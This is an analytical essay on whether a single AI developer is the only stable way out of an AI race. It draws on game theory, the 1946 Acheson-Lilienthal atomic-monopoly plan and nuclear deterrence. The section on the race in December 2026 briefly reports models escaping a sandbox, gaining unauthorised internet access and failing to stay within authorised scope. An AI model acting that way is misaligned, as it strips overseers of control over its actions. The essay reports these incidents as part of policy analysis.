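# Arguments that a single AI developer is the only stable exit from racing

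## The argument and its premises

Several companies and at least two governments are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the people involved say they would slow down if their rivals did. One argument in AI governance concludes that the only safe and lasting way out of such a race is for a single developer to remain. On this view, rivals could agree to slow down or stop, but whoever first saw a chance to pull ahead would break the agreement, and the others, expecting this, would not wait for it to happen. A sole developer, whether a firm, a state or an international body, has nobody to race against.

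The argument has a competitive version and a cooperative one. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete hard for the lead, partly because a country well ahead of its rivals could use some of that lead to work on safety and then oversee an international regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) criticises his plan and describes proposals to concentrate advanced AI research in one international body, modelled on the 1946 plans for atomic energy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

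A developer is racing when it develops AI faster than it would choose to without rivals. A cap is an agreed limit on AI capability, or on the computing power used to train or run AI. Defection means breaking such an agreement, secretly or openly, to gain an advantage. A breakout is a rapid advance from the capped level to one that gives a decisive lead.

### Two games

Take two developers who have agreed to a cap. Each can keep to it or race, so each faces four possible payoffs:

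| | Rival keeps to the cap | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps to the cap | C (cooperation) | S (waiting while the rival advances) |
| Developer races | T (breakout) | R (mutual race) |

If T > C > R > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whether its rival keeps to the cap (T > C) or races (R > S). Both therefore race and get R, although both would prefer C.

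Now suppose C is larger than T and the other payoffs keep their order. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together. Each side now does best to show restraint if the other does, but racing is still the best reply to racing. A cap can hold without any threat of punishment, provided each side trusts the other to comply.

Which game AI developers are in depends on what they think a breakout would bring them. A philosophy teacher works this out in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay of 2026 on the forum LessWrong. Let p be the probability that the AI which comes first escapes human control. W is the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, L the value of losing to a rival who manages the same, and D (for doom) the value to everyone of an AI that escapes. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. If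 both build, each has an even chance of coming first, and only the winner's AI matters. In the notation of the table:

- C = 0
- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- R = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD

R exceeds S unless doom is certain, because a developer that races has some chance of winning. Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game therefore depends on whether T exceeds C, which is 0. T falls below 0, making it an assurance game, once p exceeds W/(W + |D|). That threshold is 10% for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad.

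The same payoffs also determine how much trust a cap needs. Suppose a developer believes with probability t that its rival is keeping to the cap. Restraint then brings tC + (1 − t)S and racing brings tT + (1 − t)R. If losing is as bad as winning is good (L = −W), restraint comes out ahead when t is greater than (1 − p)W/(p|D|). With W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, the numbers are:

| p | T | C | R | S | Game | Trust needed for restraint |
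|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 11% | −0.10 | 0 | −0.99 | −1.88 | Assurance | 90% |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Assurance | 44% |
| 50% | −4.00 | 0 | −4.50 | −5.00 | Assurance | 11% |

This limits how far the essay answers the sole-developer argument. Its author concludes that a treaty between parties who are sure of each other does not strictly need enforcement, and that verification and assurance are the hard part. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that AI developers will never be sure enough of each other. Just past the crossover, a 15% suspicion of cheating is enough to restart the race.

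The calculation also treats p as one number that everybody shares, but estimates differ. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* records that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. When reporters asked Donald Trump in September 2026 whether he worried that AI might lead to human extinction, he said no, and that his concern was losing the race, according to *'Meu foco é vencer a China'* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame. A leader who puts p close to zero is playing a prisoner's dilemma whatever the other side believes. Since R exceeds S, the other side then does best to race as well, however much it fears catastrophe.

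If the argument instead assumes that an uncontrolled AI on the losing side could also cause doom, then at high values of p each developer does best to stop even while its rival races. This is the only case in which stopping alone is rational without any trust. The point comes from the author's reply to a reader of the essay.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, presents a similar model in which two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. They are competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste, both countries tend to accelerate. When the risks are larger, they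 may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one of the countries is certain to develop AGI, so it has no outcome in which a cap on AGI holds. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds cumulative catastrophic risks to a series of such games and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

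A table of this kind leaves out time. Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly can keep an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each knows that the other can punish a breach in the next round. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do if someone breaks it. The sole-developer argument depends on there being no next round after a breakout, and most of its premises are meant to establish that.

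### The six premises

Hunter Ash gave a blunt statement of the problem in a 2026 tweet, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. AI has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, in his view, and compliance with a treaty would be close to impossible to enforce: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." To get from there to a sole developer takes six premises:

1. The first developer past some threshold of capability gains a lead that its rivals cannot undo.
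2. Breakout from a cap is quick.
3. Defection is cheap, and other parties find it hard to detect in time.
4. The loser cannot retaliate.
5. Verification, the means by which parties check one another's compliance, cannot repair this.
6. A sole developer removes the problem instead of moving it.

Premises 1 to 5 support the claim that no cap among several developers can hold. On their own, they would show only that racing has no exit, so the argument needs premise 6 to establish that a single developer would be a stable exit.

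Premise 1 concerns how much the winner would gain. Those who accept it think that a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Rendall and colleagues describe the usual mechanisms, in which an AI far beyond human ability might locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and that other writers expect espionage to erode any lead. If the doubters are right, a breakout gives only a temporary advantage, so there is a next round, and ordinary punishments such as sanctions or a resumed race can keep T below C.

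Premises 2 and 3 need to be considered together because both bear on the response window, the time in which others can still detect a breakout and respond to it. If a breakout takes twelve months, inspectors notice it after three, and the other parties need another six to restart their own programmes, the cap survives with three months to spare. If the breakout takes only eight months, the same response comes a month too late.

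The evidence on speed is so far mostly opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. But the survey question was about worldwide technological progress over a period of years, while Premise 2 requires one developer to outrun the others before they can notice and react.

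On detection, the same paper notes that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. This supports premise 3, but a capability that is hard for others to measure may also be hard for the defector to measure. A government unsure whether its covert project has reached the threshold has less reason to risk a treaty for it.

Nuclear weapons make premise 4 less obvious than Ash's remark suggests. A country that loses the race to a superior AI still has its missiles when it loses, so the premise holds only if the winner can disarm the loser or the loser does not dare to fire. The loser might also act against data centres earlier, while the breakout is under way. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They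 think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were plainly improving itself at an accelerating rate. Retaliation is therefore least credible early, when it would be most useful, and this is a better argument for premise 4 than the absence of weapons.

Premise 5 is that inspection cannot make up for the rest. It is unclear whether states could verify a cap or would accept the intrusion. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave little for inspectors to count.

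That last point is also a problem for premise 6, because somebody must find covert projects elsewhere for a sole developer to remain the only one. According to a 2020 survey cited in the same paper, there were 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. If inspectors cannot catch a hidden project under a cap, it is unclear why they would catch one under a monopoly. The natural reply is that a monopolist can safely miss a few, because a covert project starts far behind and the monopolist can stay ahead of it. But the lead it needs depends on how fast the hidden rival might be moving, which the monopolist does not know. A sole developer in that position would push its AI forward faster than it would otherwise choose, so it would still be racing, even though the rival may not exist.

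### What "single developer" and "stable" can mean

Writers use "single developer" for three arrangements that have little in common politically. In the first, one firm or state wins the race. In the second, firms merge, by choice or because a government makes them. In the third, states build one joint laboratory and close their own.

Ending the race by winning it still involves all the risk that made people look for an exit. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's version also assumes that China would not start a preventive war during the race, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences.

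A merger ends only the rivalry between the companies that merge. If OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to the same company, OpenAI would have no reason to hurry because of Anthropic. But an American company that had absorbed every other American developer would still face Chinese ones, and premises 1 to 5 would still apply between the two countries. A merger would be a full exit only if it included developers from both countries, and it would then be hard to distinguish from a joint laboratory.

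A joint laboratory is itself an agreement among several parties. Any member state can leave it, and that state's scientists would take home much of what they had learned. Someone who thinks states would secretly break a cap has to explain why they would not secretly break the treaty that founded the laboratory. A possible answer is that pooled resources would keep the laboratory well ahead of anything a deserter could build. This answer depends heavily on premise 1, because the laboratory's lead must be as hard to undo as the lead its founders feared.

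"Stable" has two senses, which are easily confused in this argument. In game theory, an outcome is stable, or an equilibrium, if nobody can gain by changing course alone. Mutual racing is stable in this sense. Abraham and colleagues describe two countries "stuck" in this way, where neither can change course alone without losing out, though both would benefit if they changed together. So this kind of stability is not a reason to prefer an outcome, and a cap can also have it whenever C exceeds T.

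In the other sense, an arrangement is stable if it survives shocks such as a change of government, an accident, a false report of cheating, or an unexpected advance in algorithms. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have this kind of stability in mind in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, where they advise the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and avoid strategic disaster on any path to AGI, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. For a cap, the trust column in the table above roughly measures this stability. An agreement that needs 90% confidence will not survive many rumours, while one that needs 11% can survive a good deal of bad news. A sole developer is perfectly stable in the game theorist's sense because it has no rival who could gain by leaving. That doesn't show it would survive a shock, and if it failed, there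 would be no second developer to offset the failure.

### The race in December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the best-known leading developers, are all American. In September, Trump put the country's lead over China at about a year, Exame reported. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, though they think American talk of a race could push it into one.

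The companies' conduct this year is mixed evidence on whether any of them will stop alone. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). OpenAI, by contrast, paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model the day before OpenAI resumed (9to5Google, 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). OpenAI also shelved the October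 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

So a leading firm will accept some loss alone. The loss was small, however. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, and OpenAI spent it repairing its own containment.

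Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents, but VOA (2026) reported that it was not yet operational in mid-November. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they also reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, though VOA found no mention of it in written statements from the talks. Neither step limits training or capability. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened its chip controls days before the meeting. On 4 December Trump told journalists that whoever first achieved superiority in AI would win the technological race, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

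## The 1946 plan for a world atomic monopoly

At the start of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had promised, with Britain and Canada, to seek international control of atomic energy. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how, and the committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. Its leading scientist was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The other three were executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric.

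Seven weeks later they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It argued that no agreement among rival national programmes could be safe, and that one international organisation should therefore run every dangerous part of the field. This is an early and unusually complete version of the sole-developer argument. Writers on AI still return to it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* discusses an "International Monopoly" as a solution that many scholars and policymakers once preferred.

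### Why inspectors would not be enough

Most early proposals combined a treaty outlawing the bomb with inspectors to check that states obeyed it. The consultants started with the same approach but abandoned it, because uranium is processed in much the same way for a power station as for a bomb, and a reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium for bombs. An inspector therefore learns little from finding a reactor, since he still has to establish what its owners will do with the product. A single plant that enriches uranium by diffusion would have needed an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have had to check people as well as meters and accounts.

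Barnard and colleagues also expected the inspectors to fall behind. They argued that nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. They also thought good scientists would not want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith, and compared taking it to joining a Prohibition squad.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave most weight to rivalry between nations. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own, even if it would have kept the treaty had it trusted the others. This is an assurance game in which the players trust each other too little to cooperate. More inspectors might not help, because each accusation they made would add to the suspicion.

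### Making the activity itself illegal

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. Under an ordinary treaty, a country may run a uranium mine and breaks the rules only if the ore ends up in a bomb. If an international Atomic Development Authority has the sole right to mine uranium, any other mine is a violation from the day it opens, whatever its owner intends, and inspectors only have to find unauthorised mines. Barnard and colleagues thought that under these rules a programme large enough to be a threat would be impossible to hide, because the work from mine to bomb was so extensive and had so many unusual parts. Earlier in the same report, however, they conceded that even a vast effort might be concealed.

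The plan called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any of three problems, which were getting the raw material, making enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning either into a weapon. The Authority would therefore own uranium mines and refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and would do all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. Under light supervision, they could also generate power in larger reactors that burned "denatured" fuel, which was uranium or plutonium containing an additive that made it useless for bombs unless removed.

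The plan's line between safe and dangerous activities depended on uranium being indispensable to atomic energy. The consultants wrote that control would have been vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Most proposals to cap AI rely on computing hardware in the way the plan relied on uranium. If Rendall and colleagues are right that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available machines, AI will become hard to control for the same reason that atomic energy from clay would have been.

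The line also depended on denaturing. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies these years for lessons about later technologies such as AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note that people believed in denaturing at the time but that it is not technically possible. Doubts surfaced within weeks. A Department of State press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, had called its leading scientists together to review the question. The consultants had expected the safe reactors to supply about half of any large-scale atomic power. Without denaturing, that half would also have to go to the Authority.

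None of this requires a monopolist, because a ban on all uranium mining would make any mine just as clear a signal. Barnard and colleagues knew of suggestions to suppress the whole field and rejected them, partly because they wanted the power stations and the medical research. They also thought that an agency that only did policing would soon know less than the people it watched. The Authority was to study atomic explosives itself, so that it would be the first to learn of any new route to a bomb. Only this second reason concerns safety, and it would require the organisation meant to end the weapons race to stay at the front of weapons research for as long as anyone might be hiding a programme.

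### A year's warning

The Authority would have had no army. Its plants would stand on the territory of member states, any of which could seize them, and the consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They relied instead on a charter that would spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one state seized those on its soil, the others would still have similar plants on theirs.

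Other countries would also know about a seizure before it produced any new weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in the chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, estimates that a country would need "a year or more" after seizing the plants to make enough weapons to influence the outcome of a war. It estimates that a country that seized a safe power reactor would need two or three years to make even a small number of bombs.

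Suppose a country seizes the plants on its territory on 1 January and needs twelve months to build weapons. If the other countries take two months to decide and then seize theirs, the first country will have weapons two months before they do, provided that nobody bombs its plants first.

The 1946 monopoly would have been stable because every major power could become an atomic developer again in about a year, and knew that the others could too. Slow breakout and the ability to respond would also make a cap among several developers stable. Anyone who argues for a sole AI developer because breakout is quick and the loser cannot respond therefore cannot rely on the 1946 safeguard. A state that seized an atomic plant would still have had to build the bombs, whereas one that seized a data centre holding the most capable model would have that capability at once.

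### Baruch's version and Gromyko's

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, where he presented a revised plan in June 1946. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied on transparency and cooperation between the two powers and had not provided for immediate punishment. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters, so that no permanent member of the Security Council could block sanctions. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also shifted mining and refining to private industry. This weakened the consultants' simplest signal of a violation, because a private mine would no longer be a breach in itself.

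Baruch's sequence for disarmament was mostly a stricter version of the consultants' sequence. The consultants had put control of raw materials first and had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch insisted that the process begin with a survey of Soviet resources, when the Americans would give up little in return. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through while losing almost nothing.

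Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, which in practice meant the United States would destroy its own. Each country's domestic law would set the penalties for violations, and the veto would stay. Two UN committees would oversee information exchange and compliance. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Moscow made the offer for propaganda and did not expect anyone to accept it, and that the American side had given up hope by the middle of the year and was negotiating for propaganda too.

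The public quarrel was largely about the Security Council veto, which hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war, whatever the Council did.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The commission ended in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957 (Signore Galilei, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes*, 2026).

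### Who gives up what first

Wallace thought the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch's plan asked it to disclose both at once. The United States could then have withdrawn with its bombs intact, knowing what the Soviet Union had and where. Gromyko's proposed sequence exposed the Americans in the same way. After three months they would have had no bombs, and they would have depended on a committee under a Soviet veto for reassurance about Soviet laboratories.

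Such a plan can fail even if both sides would like to see it completed. Let the side that moves first get c if the other carries the plan through, s if the other quits halfway, and r if nobody starts. If it believes with probability q that the other will carry on, it should start only when qc + (1 − q)s is greater than r, which means

q > (r − s)/(c − s).

With c = 3, r = 1 and s = 0, it needs to be 33% confident. If a halfway exit would leave it open to attack, and s = −7, it needs to be 80% confident.

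Smaller steps put less at risk at a time, and American officials had tried this approach. Vannevar Bush, who had led wartime research, drew up a plan in stages in November 1945. A State Department version a month later let each stage begin before the previous one was complete. But some steps are hard to divide, because a country that gives another a map of its uranium deposits cannot take that information back.

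Zaidi and Dafoe also describe an obstacle that no change to the schedule could have removed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure American leaders would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's existence, because the findings could have guided a preventive attack.

Stalin may not have wanted a treaty on any schedule. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, seems not to have feared an arms race, and thought he could catch up. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin knew Truman would keep his. This could mean that the Soviet Union, as the follower, would have raced regardless, or that it raced because the United States, as the leader, would not disarm.

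Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure had more than one sufficient cause, and this seems right. The order of the steps was enough to stop the plan, but changing it would probably not have saved it. They can imagine success under conditions far from those of 1946, such as parity in both atomic and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

The monopoly was never established, so nobody had the chance to defect, and there is no evidence from 1946 on whether it would have been stable. Zaidi and Dafoe think it might have broken down quickly. The sole-developer argument compares a cap with a monopoly as if both already existed, but getting to a monopoly is harder for the leader. Under a cap that freezes everyone in place, the leader gives up only future progress. The consultants' plan also required it to hand over its plants, its bombs and its knowledge.

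### The premises after 1946

Barnard and colleagues expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years, so they did not hold the first premise, that the leader gains a lead its rivals cannot undo. The monopoly lasted less than three and a half years. The United States did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union, though several generals favoured a preventive war and the philosopher Bertrand Russell at one point called for threatening one. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this restraint to a war-weary public, overconfidence about the American lead and ignorance of how far the Soviet programme had got. The United States also had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, so the episode is better evidence that a leader may hold back than that it could never have dominated. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a difference that favours the premise for AI. Extra nuclear weapons are of little use to a country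 that can already retaliate after the worst attack, while AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful.

Their seizure scheme also required the second and fourth premises, quick breakout and a helpless loser, to be false. The Soviet arsenal built after 1949 was a much larger counterexample to the fourth. Their view of the third premise, that defection is easy and hidden, depended on the rules. They expected cheating to be hard to detect if inspectors monitored national programmes, but easy to detect once the Authority owned everything dangerous. The Soviet test surprised most American intelligence and military planners, but there were no inspectors in the Soviet Union, so the surprise does not show that inspection would have failed.

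The plan's proponents relied most on the fifth premise, that verification cannot make rival programmes safe, which later decades partly contradicted. Maurer (2018) describes how daunting it seemed in the 1940s to monitor the whole earth for signs of nuclear tests, which required new technologies combined with new organisations. But a test can be detected only after the bomb has been built. Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. Such enforcement was certainly easier to achieve, but it promised less. France and China both tested their first bombs after the International Atomic Energy Agency began work.

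The sixth premise, that a sole developer removes the rivalry, had critics before the talks failed. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, said in 1946 that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". The United States and its allies dominated the UN at the time. If he was right, the two powers would have kept competing inside the Authority over its staff, votes and plant sites.

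## How rival nuclear arsenals became stable

After talks on an international atomic monopoly failed, the United States kept its own monopoly until the Soviet test of August 1949. Within about a decade the two powers could destroy each other, and neither has launched a nuclear attack on the other since. This is a difficult case for the sole-developer argument, because neither side had won the race or trusted the other.

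### A monopoly of a few bombs

The American arsenal was tiny while no other country had nuclear weapons. The table compares official American counts, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, with older estimates of Soviet warheads, which the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reproduces in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

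| Year | United States | Soviet Union (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |

About a month after Hiroshima, the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs. The official count of US bombs did not pass that number until 1949.

The bombs were also hard to use. According to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, the models then in stock each weighed over five tons, and the armed forces normally kept them in parts. A trained crew needed almost a day to assemble one, and a bomber then had to get it to a target in the Soviet Union.

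Politics also kept American leaders from starting the preventive war that some generals wanted. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites the public's war-weariness and the leaders' reluctance to be seen as the aggressor.

The United States kept a large lead in nuclear weapons after its monopoly ended. It had about sixty times as many as the Soviet Union in 1950 and still nearly twelve times as many in 1960, but it did not turn this lead into lasting control over its rival. This is some evidence against the first premise, that the leader gains a lead its rivals cannot undo. The evidence is limited because, by the official count, the United States had more than 50 bombs while the Soviet Union had none for little more than a year. An AI leader that gained its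 advantage faster and could use it at once might be in a stronger position.

### How a second strike removes the reward for the first

Suppose two enemies each keep all their bombs at a few known airfields. Whichever attacks first can destroy the other's bombs on the ground without fear of retaliation. Each side gains by attacking a peaceful rival, and the fear that the other is about to attack gives each a further reason to do so. In the earlier notation for the two games, T > C and R > S, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

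Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a rival's best first attack. Say a country has N weapons, a share p of them would survive, and the attacker is unwilling to suffer k hits in return. Retaliation deters the attack if

pN ≥ k.

If the defender has 200 weapons (N = 200) and the threat of 10 hits is enough to deter an attack (k = 10), an attacker that destroys 90% of the weapons still faces 20, twice the number needed to deter it. To leave fewer than 10, it would have to destroy more than 95%. If the defender builds another 200 weapons that are just as easy to hit, that threshold rises to 97.5%. Missile defence helps the attacker. If the attacker could shoot down 60% of those 20 surviving weapons, it would suffer only 8 hits and might take the risk.

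Deterrence can work with a small arsenal. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) reports that Britain had about 225 warheads in 2013 and kept one submarine on patrol with up to 48 of them. If an attack had destroyed all the others, up to about 21% of the arsenal would have survived.

When both sides have survivable weapons, a country that attacks a peaceful rival loses its own cities, so T falls below C. S also rises until it is close to R, because a country that waits and is hit can still retaliate, and ends up little worse off than if it had fired first. The rise in S lets enemies keep the peace without trusting each other, because when S equals R, restraint is better than attack as long as there is any chance that the rival will stay peaceful. In the earlier AI example, S was well below R, so a cap needed as much as 90% confidence.

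A capability is offence-dominant when attacking costs less than defending. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, since building another missile has always been cheaper than building the means to stop it. This helped make rival arsenals stable, because a country that cannot protect its cities has to take retaliation seriously. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon traces the point to the strategist Thomas Schelling. A country with nuclear weapons can strike an enemy's population without first defeating its army, so it can still destroy the enemy's cities even when it is losing the war.

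Offence-dominance alone therefore does not establish the fourth premise, that the loser cannot retaliate. To prevent retaliation, the attacker must be able to destroy or disable the weapons the loser would retaliate with, which is much harder than destroying cities. AI might make many kinds of attack easy without making this one possible.

But second-strike capability did not stop the two powers from building more weapons. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Department of Energy (2024), and the world total passed 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The rivals survived decades of racing because a warhead in storage does little harm. But if an AI can escape human control while its developer is still building or testing it, an AI race is dangerous even when nobody attacks. The nuclear case shows that rivals can coexist without a winner, but it gives no reason to expect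 them to slow down.

### The conditions that helped

Several features of nuclear weapons made this balance easier to reach, and AI shares only some of them.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable forces | Submarines and mobile launchers can outlast an attack | A nuclear-armed loser keeps these forces, unless AI can find or disable them |
| Slow, visible build-up | The United States took eight years to pass 1,000 warheads | Data centres are visible, but better software is not |
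| Scarce material | Plutonium and enriched uranium come from large, specialised plants | Advanced chips are scarce, but have many civilian uses |
| Long warning | A new arsenal takes years to build | In a fast takeoff, perhaps weeks or months |
| A plateau | Once retaliation is secure, more weapons add little | No obvious plateau |

Chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material in AI. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that few companies make the most advanced chips, so it is feasible to know where they are. But he doubts that outside observers could tell from visible signs whether a data centre was doing civilian or military work. A uranium enrichment plant has a much narrower range of uses.

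Stability depended on warning that a rival was building an arsenal, rather than on warning of an attack. Attack warning has been short since the arrival of long-range missiles, which take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. Survivable forces such as submarines make up for this, because a country that has them does not have to decide how to respond within those 30 minutes.

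Nuclear arsenals might also supply the plateau that AI lacks, a point past which further advantage brings little extra power over a rival. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth, yet have little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. If that advantage achieves so little against a small nuclear arsenal, the extra wealth from better AI may achieve little too. Four of the five conditions for stability look worse for AI than for nuclear weapons, but the consequences depend largely on the remaining one, whether retaliatory forces would still survive.

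### Could AI find or disable the weapons?

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, addressed this question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani describes three ways to prevent a rival's second strike: destroying all its weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles that survive. She and Winter-Levy expect AI to help with all three, but probably not enough to rule out a second strike.

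Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for them, which is getting harder as the ocean gets noisier and submarines get quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines from underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine would have failed. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that threatened countries could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

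Mobile launchers are more exposed. American agencies collect more images and signals than their analysts can read, and AI is well suited to sorting through them. But a defender without comparable AI can still cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive its launchers faster. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems. Cyberattacks on such a network might delay retaliation, but an attacker could not test its malware on the real target without seeming to start a war. British submarines carry sealed letters that may instruct their commanders to fire if the country has been destroyed.

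Pimpale (2026) takes the opposite view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that cost has made disarming strikes impossible and that AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country well ahead in AI could then afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival could build more missiles, but each would cost the rival more to build than it would cost the leader to counter.

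His own figures give this argument less support than it needs. He imagines a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, without counting any decoys the missile might carry.

Pimpale also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of production. His partial answer is that many components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. A satellite's star tracker, for example, can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. The savings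 he expects therefore depend on automation throughout the supply chain.

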